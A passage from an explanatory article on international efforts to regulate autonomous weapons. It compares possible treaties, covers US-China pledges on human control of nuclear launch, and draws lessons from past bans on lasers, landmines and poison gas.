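Singapore, which shares the hope for binding rules, argued for patience because a treaty could hardly be effective without the states most able to develop and use the weapons. India raised the related concern that countries live in different "security realities". A government with a hostile, well-armed neighbour has more to lose from a treaty that the neighbour ignores.

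### What each agreement would stop

| Agreement | What it would stop | What it would still allow | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Drones that hunt soldiers or civilians by themselves | Autonomous attacks on vehicles and buildings, even with people inside | Partly, from the code in captured weapons |
| Required level of human control | Attacks with less control than the rule demands | Bulk approval of many attacks, if the rule is loose | From approval logs, if the owner shares them |
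| Shared testing standards | Fielding a weapon after too few or too easy trials | Well-tested weapons that need no approval | From published trial results |
| Incidents agreement | Some accidental clashes and misread signals | All the weapons | By watching how the other side's machines behave |
| Human control of nuclear launch | A machine launching nuclear weapons by itself | Every autonomous conventional weapon | Hardly at all |

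The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects are unpredictable. The ban on targeting people has a clear moral purpose but would miss some of the worst cases, such as the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, which appears to have been looking for petrol stations. Finding code that recognises people on a drone also would not prove a violation, because a drone with terminal guidance needs that code to follow a soldier its pilot has chosen.

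Requiring a level of human control could stop more, depending on what counts as control. Turkey reads the September text as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On a generous reading, the decision to launch could then count as enough control. A stricter rule might limit how long a drone may search. If a drone flies at 100 km/h and must find its target within ten minutes, it cannot attack anything more than about 17 kilometres from where its search began. Investigators could check that limit against where the drone was launched and where it exploded, which is easier than proving what its operator saw.

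Testing standards would directly address hasty deployment, and rivals have some reason to adopt common ones, because a malfunctioning drone can cause a crisis for both sides. India and the United States have each proposed that states exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and France wants experts to discuss testing. But better testing might encourage militaries to use these weapons more widely, and a state that explains its methods may help a rival build a better weapon.

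The choice of forum also affects what states will accept. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI that set up informal exchanges between states in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Less than a year later, the United States recommended voluntary exchanges within the CCW, where it has a veto.

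An incidents agreement would require the least of its members. It could follow the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which set rules for how their crews manoeuvred and signalled near each other and required officers to meet every year to discuss complaints. It did not limit the size of either navy. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States could agree to keep their drones a set distance from each other's ships, or to require a person's approval before a drone on peacetime patrol returns fire. Each side would see some violations for itself, which is a large advantage over rules about software.

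### Leaving the consensus rule behind

Supporters could also write a treaty without Russia and the United States. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a place to start if the CCW failed. The Assembly can decide by vote, and 163 votes would be more than enough. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. That could start talks, but Russia would probably insist on consensus there too.

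A treaty negotiated by vote could include the strict rules dropped from the September text, but it would bind only the states that joined. Several of the main exporters of armed drones are likely to stay out. Israel and the United States voted against calling for negotiations, and Turkey has said that the Geneva text should not lead to a binding treaty. The treaty might therefore do little to limit supply, though it could stop member states from buying. South Africa wants negotiations on binding rules but warned against moving them out of the CCW because competing forums could deepen the divisions.

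### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress on narrower questions. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is a one-sentence statement of political intent, with no inspections. But it was easy for both governments to accept, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and each can cite it if the other starts to back away from it.

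Turning that principle into a wider commitment has been harder. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. It covered much more than the launch decision, which may explain why the United States opposed it after accepting the sentence in Lima.

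After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If one side's drone crashed into the other's ship, for example, the drone's owner could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel does not limit any weapon, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

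### Whether only the scrupulous would comply

In some circumstances, but not all, past bans support the common objection that any ban will help ruthless states because only careful states will obey it.

The ban on blinding lasers has largely held. States adopted it as a CCW protocol in 1995, when China had already offered such a weapon for export and the US Army was preparing to produce one. No army is known to have used lasers to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale since. The protocol has no inspections, but armies lost little by giving these weapons up because they had other ways to disable soldiers and could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons are much more useful, and some are already in service.

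Landmines are a closer comparison because they are cheap, useful and able to attack without a person approving each strike. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of states wrote their own treaty and signed it in Ottawa the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, the treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so a treaty can achieve a good deal without the great powers.

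The mine ban treaty has held up less well among the states that border Russia, which has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving. Under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead. These are careful governments, and they concluded that it was too dangerous to keep a restraint Russia did not share. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably come under the same strain in the states that border Russia.

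The history of poison gas shows why a treaty's wording matters. In 1899, Germany and several other European powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead, which let it claim to have followed the wording. A government could similarly exploit a loose definition of an autonomous weapon.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas but not its production, and many states reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Ethiopia could not retaliate. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks, but neither used gas against the other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation made this restraint much easier to maintain, though it was not the only reason for it.

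The later Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession as well as use and provided for inspections. Inspectors could verify the destruction of declared stockpiles because gas has to be made and stored somewhere. Even so, international investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Inspectors checking for a human approval step in a weapon's software would have much less to find than they do at a chemical plant.

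A promise not to use autonomous weapons first may therefore be more realistic than a ban on having them. A military can remove human approval quickly, which makes cheating hard to detect but also lets the victim respond quickly. A state that had built and tested an autonomous mode but kept it switched off would lose less if its rival broke the agreement. But both sides would then have the weapons ready, and in a crisis either might switch them on for fear that the other already had. Such a promise would also do little for a small state without autonomous weapons, which would be in much the same position as Ethiopia.
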